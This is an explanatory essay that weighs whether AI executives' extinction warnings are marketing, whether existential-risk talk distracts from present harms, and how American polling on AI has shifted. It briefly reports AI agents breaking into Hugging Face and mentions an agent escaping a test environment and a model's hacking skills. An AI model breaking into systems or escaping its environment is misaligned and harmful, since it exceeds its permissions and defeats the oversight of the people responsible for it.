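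Alex Kantrowitz, the journalist behind Big Technology, argues that the warnings do the opposite of good marketing. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he writes. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians responded to the Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and for pauses on building data centres. This response could reduce the companies' revenue and harm their stock market listings, just when they needed rapid growth to justify their valuations.

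The economist Noah Smith makes the same point in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). He imagines a salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family, and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would show the man out and call the FBI. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* draws a different lesson from a similar comparison. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on how its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and saying it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls this "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to stop. His example shows well that the warnings are irresponsible if the company intends to do nothing about them. It is less useful to people who call the warnings marketing, because nobody would buy the truck.

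Serazio could answer that the warnings have more than one audience. The same sentence may put off households and make investors fear missing out, and before a share sale a company cares mostly about investors. That is plausible, but it could be tested, for instance by showing investors the same company with and without a warning and asking what they would pay. Serazio's own research gives some evidence about households. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. If fear sold subscriptions, companies would presumably use it in their commercials.

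Smith also describes a subtler sales pitch, in which a company says its version of a dangerous product is less likely to kill you than a competitor's. This suits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because Anthropic's reputation rests on safety. Coxon changed employers because of that reputation, but later decided it wasn't good enough. So warnings can help one company recruit staff and win customers from another while making the whole industry less popular.

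Whether the regulation charge is fair depends on the rule. If every developer had to pay for a $10 million audit, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close. In 2023, Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. That could have had the same effect, although he wanted licensing to apply only above a certain level of capability. OpenAI again called for mandatory national safety rules the day after Coxon resigned.

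By contrast, under the waiting period that Amodei proposed for powerful new models, the company with the best model has the most to lose, and competitors whose models are too weak to fall under the rule could use the time to catch up. Anthropic has also accepted a 14-day version that applies to no other company, which it would be unlikely to do if it aimed to burden its competitors. Smith, who knows that many people see Anthropic's lobbying for regulation as a way to protect established companies, thinks the fears behind it are sincere. But a sincere company can still prefer rules that suit it, so legislators should examine each proposal on its merits.

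### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Fears of AI catastrophe are older than the companies that sell chatbots, which suggests that those companies did not invent them as marketing. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good gave their warnings in the 1960s. Bostrom's book came out the year before OpenAI was founded, and Stephen Hawking, who had no AI to sell, made similar predictions. Smith adds that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about a third of the roughly 800 AI researchers who answered one question put the chance of human extinction or a comparable outcome at 10% or more. Most of these published researchers were not speaking for Anthropic or OpenAI.

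The early dates show that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be using it. Seymour notes that the danger of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a counterweight to DeepMind, which Google had bought. He cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Elon Musk, an early investor, says that climate change won't kill everyone but AI could. So the fear was helping to attract money and talent years before OpenAI had anything to sell. Altman seems to have shared it. He told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, gas masks and a piece of land he could fly to, in case of disasters that included an attack by AI.

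Critics outside the companies can also have interests. Kantrowitz writes that speaking out against AI companies can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings. The same applies to people who call the warnings marketing, since scepticism about AI also sells books and magazines.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

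Even if somebody proved that Anthropic had planned every warning to raise its share price, AI would be exactly as dangerous as before. Inferring that a claim is false from where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for a common form of it, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains how he came to be mistaken without first showing that he is. Similarly, a smoke alarm salesman has an obvious reason to tell people that their wiring is dangerous, but they would need an electrician to inspect it to find out whether he is right.

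Motives still matter when the speaker's word is the only evidence. A warning is informative to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet if there were no danger. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. An expert who profits from warnings might warn 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, so a warning should raise the estimate to only about 14%.

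In the extreme case, the second expert would give the warning whatever the facts were, and the listener should stay at 10%. The estimate shouldn't fall to zero, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. People who dismiss the risk of catastrophe because the warnings are marketing mistakenly treat them as such evidence. They may have good reasons for starting with a low estimate, but then their dismissal rests on those reasons rather than on the marketing.

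The calculation also shows why some statements by insiders deserve more weight than others. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan is more credible than his claim that it was trying its best, because the company had little to gain from the admission. The motive stops mattering once other people can check the claim. Readers don't have to trust Anthropic about Mythos's hacking skills, because the AI Security Institute has now tested them.

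No one can test an estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade in that way, so a lot depends on the speaker's judgement, and good judgement takes more than honesty. Ball's complaint about the news coverage applies here. Knowing how to train a model is relevant to predicting what the next model will be able to do, but the chance of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond, and a 27-year-old specialist in pretraining has no special knowledge of that. Bender's advice that journalists consult many different kinds of experts is good even if Coxon and Hubinger mean every word.

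### What exposing hype leaves out

Some critics on the left think the whole argument about hype misses the point. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, agree that hype is common and that people should correct false claims. But they describe the charge of hype as a technical objection, limited to whether a tool can do what its seller promises. They see AI as a set of political projects that may succeed even when the tool works badly.

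One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to search social media for foreigners whose visas it might cancel. The software will certainly flag some of the wrong people. They argue that if the aim is to make foreigners afraid to speak, these mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Showing that the software is less accurate than its makers claim would therefore not reduce the fear.

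Their other main example is wages. Bender and Hanna describe predictions that AI will replace workers as advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree that the predictions advertise AI to investors and employers, but add that they also threaten workers. An employer can use that threat to hold down pay before any machine has replaced anyone. The machine doesn't have to be as good as the worker. Cheap furniture and fast fashion took over much of their markets with worse products that cost far less.

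This usefully corrects people who believe exposing exaggeration is enough. The argument applies less well to warnings of catastrophe, where it matters enormously whether the claim is true. Even with wages, the quality of the tool matters more than Blix and Glimmer suggest, since a threat to replace workers gets weaker each time an employer carries it out and has to hire the workers back.

The left is also divided about the warnings themselves. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses the left of largely refusing to engage seriously with the technology and leaving the debate to the right. Yet eight days before Jacobin ran Seymour's article, it published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risks from AI as real and argues that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Lovely and Seymour disagree about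 whether AI could escape human control, but both want people outside the companies to have more say over it.

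## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some researchers who study biased algorithms, exploited workers and other present harms think that talk of extinction, even when sincere, does damage by taking attention away from these more urgent problems.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the charge on 31 March 2023, in reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on LLMs, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The claim that it addressed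 none of them was an exaggeration, since they also welcomed its call for watermarks on synthetic media. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

That June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), says it likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

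People who call talk of extinction a distraction are claiming that it has drawn attention away from present harms and that extinction matters less than those harms. The first claim is easier to test, but the answer could differ for public concern, news coverage, research money and legislators' time. The second depends on how likely extinction is, which no study of attention can show.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

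The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The experiments had 10,800 participants in all, and nobody took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

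Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would have the same style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

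| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

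The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. With one exception, they did not make people take immediate harms less seriously, and in Study 1 they made people take those harms more seriously.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The fall disappeared in the larger Study 3, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check their earlier results. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in each category, whereas Study 2 asked about only one. The paper's title therefore claims slightly more than its results support. If headlines like these reduce concern about immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

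In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd taken literally, because one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. People may choose a high number for anything very bad. So Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that respondents are much more concerned about immediate harms reflects what people expect to happen, not which outcome they think would be worse.

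The experiments measured attitudes just after participants read five headlines once, and years of coverage could have a different effect. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between risks. Someone could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

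A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding about individuals but treats the question as still open for funding, regulation and agenda-setting. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

### News coverage

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented journalism that emphasizes claims about extinction. Such articles are a small part of the coverage, however. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI. They used an LLM to sort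 the effects into categories, and one article could count in several.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

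Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. These shares are approximate. The researchers checked the LLM's work against their own and found that it had put about 15% of the effects in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they were looking for, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Still, the shares would have to be very far off for extinction to have been the main subject.

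Environmental damage is a better example for critics, since existential risk appeared in almost four times as many articles. But this difference doesn't show that coverage of existential risk reduced coverage of environmental damage.

The same three researchers compared American outlets by their politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In articles about the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable chatbots. If coverage of extinction reduced coverage of present harms, right-wing outlets should have written less about those harms in general. They did write less about economic and environmental harms (25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% on the left). But they wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% compared with 24.9%). In those articles they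 often complained that AI was biased against conservatives, so politics explains the pattern better than distraction does.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a newer study of three leading American newspapers, also found that coverage emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. None of these studies tests displacement directly, which would require comparing coverage of present harms before and after a burst of news about extinction. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 would be a good test case because it put extinction on the evening news. The 27-country sample doesn't cover it, since it ends almost two years earlier.

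### Research money

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Her own organisation's funding had recently gone up. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction. DAIR received $1 million over three years from the same foundation in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged to spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, without giving a deadline.

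The AI governance researcher who gathered these figures places himself closer to the people worried about extinction, so he had a stake in the answer. The sums are not in doubt, but they are limited evidence. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the decisions of August 2023 may have been partly made before the publicity. Two organisations are also a small sample, and both might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

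Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk to three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. If that is right, work on extinction gained a lot of money, but work on bias did not necessarily lose any. Donors who care mainly about human survival might not have funded research on mortgage algorithms instead. Work on extinction is more likely to displace work on bias where both depend on one budget, as they may at a public research agency or a company.

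### Legislators' time

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument premise by premise and judge it largely unsupported. They point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one that addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that discussing extinction can draw attention to other risks, because people who ask how AI might cause a catastrophe have to consider many ways it can go wrong.

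Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The examples are accurate, but they are only examples. The veto shows that worries about catastrophe didn't prevail in California that year, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had still spent time on the bill. A count of bills and hearings on each kind of risk, continued through 2025 and 2026, would be much better evidence.

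The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. This reasonably explains the choice, but most of the sessions still dealt with one kind of risk. Whether this reduced attention to present harms depends on what the government would have done otherwise, and it might not have held a summit on bias at all.

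*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee found fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. The article itself argues that neither side of this debate pays enough attention to poorer countries. Kenya, for example, went through misinformation wars before LLMs existed.

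Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology and is not an ally of the people who predict extinction, once made the distraction argument. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong about both individual opinion and policy. He thought that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

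### The opposite charge

Some people who worry about catastrophe think that concern for present harms has become an excuse for not preparing. Price criticizes Nature on the grounds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, he suggests a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

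Price is right that "unlikely" is not a good enough reason to dismiss extinction, and Nature's editors gave little other reason. His principle is less useful for deciding how to divide a fixed budget between a possible catastrophe and harms that are certainly happening. He doesn't claim otherwise, and he recommends that the same institutions deal with both.

People in the AI industry have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the British summit's focus on existential risk. This complicates the claim in the Nature editorial that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by weakening the case for regulation. Companies that build large models can also gain if legislators drop rules aimed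 at those models, and they can argue for this respectably by pointing to present harms.

Such an appeal is more credible when the person making it supports rules on present harms. The Stochastic Parrots group does, since it called in its statement for a legal duty to disclose training data and for companies to answer for what their systems produce. Newsom's record is mixed. He said he vetoed the bill partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, and partly because it would burden California's companies. But he signed the bills on deepfakes, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

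Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle this charge, because the hypothesis they tested is only about how extinction headlines affect concern about immediate harms. Headlines about bias could still make readers less worried about catastrophe.

### Rules that would serve both concerns

The two sides wanted some of the same things from the start. The pause letter asked for audits, liability and watermarks, and its critics asked for transparency, accountability and clear labels on synthetic media. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction.

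Present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity without becoming AGI. For example, widespread and convincing false information would make it harder for a country to respond to a deadly pandemic. If so, some of the money spent on countering misinformation also helps reduce the risk of catastrophe.

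Incident reporting is probably the easiest rule for both sides to accept. Companies would have to report serious failures to a regulator, whether a hiring program that rejects qualified women or an agent that escapes from a test environment. The regulator would gradually collect the records that both sides now lack. Outside audits are also useful to both sides, since an auditor with access to a model can test it for bias and for the ability to break into computers.

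The overlap has limits. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Her case appears in the American news coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied. A law that covers only the most powerful models would not have protected her, and an audit of facial recognition would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which makes sense to people worried about discrimination but may seem useless to people worried about losing control of AI. A law can require tests for both kinds of harm, but the tests need different specialists, and a regulator that can afford only one team would have to choose between them.

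## How has public opinion of AI changed, and what changed it?

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2021, and most of the measured increase in negative views came before the extinction warnings of September 2026. Fear of job losses is the most likely cause of the latest increase. There is little sign that executives' warnings made people more pessimistic about AI in general, though the warnings may have changed what people think about extinction.

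### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Most surveys on AI capture a single moment, according to Our World in Data, and few pollsters have repeated the same question for long enough to track changes in opinion. Pew Research Center has the longest useful series, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports its latest results. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly question about harm and good, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the third result for a similar question about people's daily lives. Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

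| Poll | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
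| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Almost all of the rise in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period. Gallup's figure fell after 2023 and then went back up, so by that measure Americans are about as negative as they were three years ago. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, 73% were worried about increased use of AI, up only slightly from 68% in 2023 (Lange and Rozen, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

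Quinnipiac's 11-point rise within a year looks more dramatic, partly because its question has no middle answer. The share of people giving no opinion fell from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Much of the rise could therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

The overall level of concern in Pew's surveys has been steady since 2023, but it rose among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, and fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 56% to 47%.

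### Three polls on extinction

Pollsters asked Americans in three polls within about a month in autumn 2026 whether AI might wipe out humanity. The research firm Public First conducted one for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026), and ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos conducted another (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Headline result | Strongest answers |
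|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% a significant risk or almost certain |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% a high risk | 33% a high risk |

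The headline figures differ by 40 points but do not conflict. A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone might well tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and tell Public First that the risk is moderate, but she would probably not tell Ipsos that it is high. The same opinion would then put her among Quinnipiac's 73% and Public First's 63%, but not among Ipsos's 33%.

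The strongest answers are much closer together, between 33% and 38%. Roughly a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and another third are worried to some degree. This summary is only approximate, because someone can be very concerned about extinction while thinking its probability is only 1%.

Polls that word the question differently get different results. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned and only 14% very concerned. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled that May and June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These polls came before September's warnings, so some of the difference might be a real change in opinion, but comparing answers to different questions can't show how much.

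Jain's poll also suggests that many people hold these beliefs loosely. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. While 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, only about 2% thought extinction likely and did. Some of the first group may think that politicians can do nothing about it, but people who firmly expected human extinction would presumably rank it above issues such as petrol prices. Similarly, Android Central (2025) ran a headline saying that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, but in the Yahoo/YouGov poll it reports, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

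Support for slowing AI down depends on wording too. In Politico's poll 48% favoured a pause, and in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Depending on which poll they cite, campaigners can therefore say that about half or about three-quarters of Americans want AI development slowed or paused.

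Poll results depend on who is surveyed as well as how the questions are worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, however they phrased the question. He leaves out online panels that anyone can join, which can give misleading results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, only 3% did. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, so its figures need more caution.

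### Do people believe the warnings or distrust the companies?

In the same September poll in which 73% were concerned about human survival, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must have given both answers, so about half of Americans or more do not trust these leaders but share a fear that some of them have expressed.

People can hold both views in at least two ways. One person may think that an executive is honest about the danger but reckless to keep building the technology, which is close to what Jacob Coxon said about his former employers. Another may have her own reasons to worry and think that executives exaggerate. Quinnipiac's question didn't separate honesty from competence or good intentions, so both people would have said they had little trust.

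The September Reuters/Ipsos poll gives some support to the first explanation. 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Someone who thought the danger was a marketing invention would have little reason to worry that companies were doing too little about it. But "serious harm" could also mean unemployment or fraud, so the result doesn't show that people believe the warnings about extinction.

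People also think AI companies have mixed motives. In a CBS News (2026) poll from May, 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers, but 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have thought the companies were seeking both power and scientific and medical advances.

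The danger that most worries the public differs somewhat from the one in Coxon's warning. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in mid-September. Some people who told Quinnipiac that AI could threaten human survival may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a foreign army using it.

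Trust was also low before the September warnings. In May, Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Quinnipiac's September figure for trust in leaders of AI companies was 24%. The questions differed, but the results suggest that most people already distrusted the industry.

Pollsters don't seem to have asked directly whether people think the warnings are sincere or exaggerated. They would need to ask separately whether company leaders believe what they say about the danger and whether the danger is real. The answers would show how many people think the leaders are sincere but mistaken, or insincere about a real danger.

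### What can a trend show about causes?

The main possible causes of the change in public opinion are executives' warnings, real incidents, fear for jobs, data centres and everyday use of AI. Most of these grew together during 2025 and 2026, so the trend in opinion alone cannot show how much each of them contributed.

A trend in opinion is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. An event can't have caused a change in opinion that came before it. If a possible cause grows sharply while opinion stays the same, it probably had little effect, unless something else pushed opinion the other way. Comparing groups or interviewing the same people twice can also help.

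### Jobs

Fear for jobs rose as opinion of AI worsened. The March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 percentage points over the same period. Both increases came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and before September's warnings, so none of those events can explain them.

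The pattern by age also fits. The table shows the change in Pew's figures from 2024 to 2026, in percentage points.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

Groups whose fear for jobs grew more also became more concerned about AI in general. Gallup found a similar change among adults under 30. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

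The match in Pew's figures could partly be luck, since there are only four age groups and each has a sampling error of several points. The cause could also run the other way, since people who have come to dislike AI may expect the worst from it in every area, including jobs.

Most workers also don't expect to lose their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. If people fear for the labour market more than for themselves, they have probably formed this view from news and conversation as well as from experience. Executives' forecasts of mass job loss may be part of that news, so fear for jobs may be partly connected to hype, even if it is separate from warnings of extinction.

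### Data centres and party politics

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly, but it doesn't seem to have made people more negative about AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

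If anger about data centres were a major cause of negative views of AI, those views should have worsened over the same four months. People also object to data centres for local reasons. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as distinct kinds of opposition to AI.

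Party loyalty may also have had some influence. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Roser reports that a year later the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Trump's enthusiasm for AI could have reassured his supporters and put off his opponents. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and have since diverged.

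But Republicans have become more opposed to data centres near their homes, despite their loyalty to Trump. In Annenberg's surveys, the share opposed rose from 39% to 54%, slightly more than the rise among Democrats. In Gallup's survey, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group.

### Everyday use

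Frequent users of AI have a better opinion of it than people who use it less. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country. The share was 40% among those who had used it once or a few times and 29% among those who had used it many times or almost every day.

Using AI may make people more favourable towards it, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports a similar link in a Chapman University survey, and its correspondent couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, but opinion of AI got worse. If use had a strong positive effect, opinion should have improved as use spread.

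Frequent users are also more positive about some effects of AI than others. In Annenberg's survey, 44% of frequent users expected AI to be good for education, compared with 14% of non-users. But nearly equal shares, 69% of frequent users and 68% of non-users, expected it to be bad for privacy. People who use a chatbot may see that it can explain algebra, but they don't see what the company does with their data.

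In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents rated their own knowledge, but the result is still evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes mostly from ignorance.

Many people also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but people were almost evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%). A student might find a chatbot useful and still expect it to take the job she is studying for. More use could therefore improve people's opinion of the tools without changing their opinion of AI as a whole.

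### Incidents and warnings

Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, from May 2026, suggests that AI companies' own warnings have helped turn the public against them, citing Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. But Quinnipiac measured its large rise in expected harm before that announcement. Annenberg ran one survey before the announcement and one after, and the share expecting a negative impact didn't rise between them.

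The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei in September 2026 are a stronger test because they were much more prominent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Yet the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, compared with 55% in March.

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably somewhere between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. The warnings could still have had a small effect, but a large one is unlikely unless something else improved people's opinion at the same time. The same is true of the Hugging Face break-in, which also happened between the two polls.

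The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points between August and September, to its highest level since March. The September poll alone had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could easily be chance.

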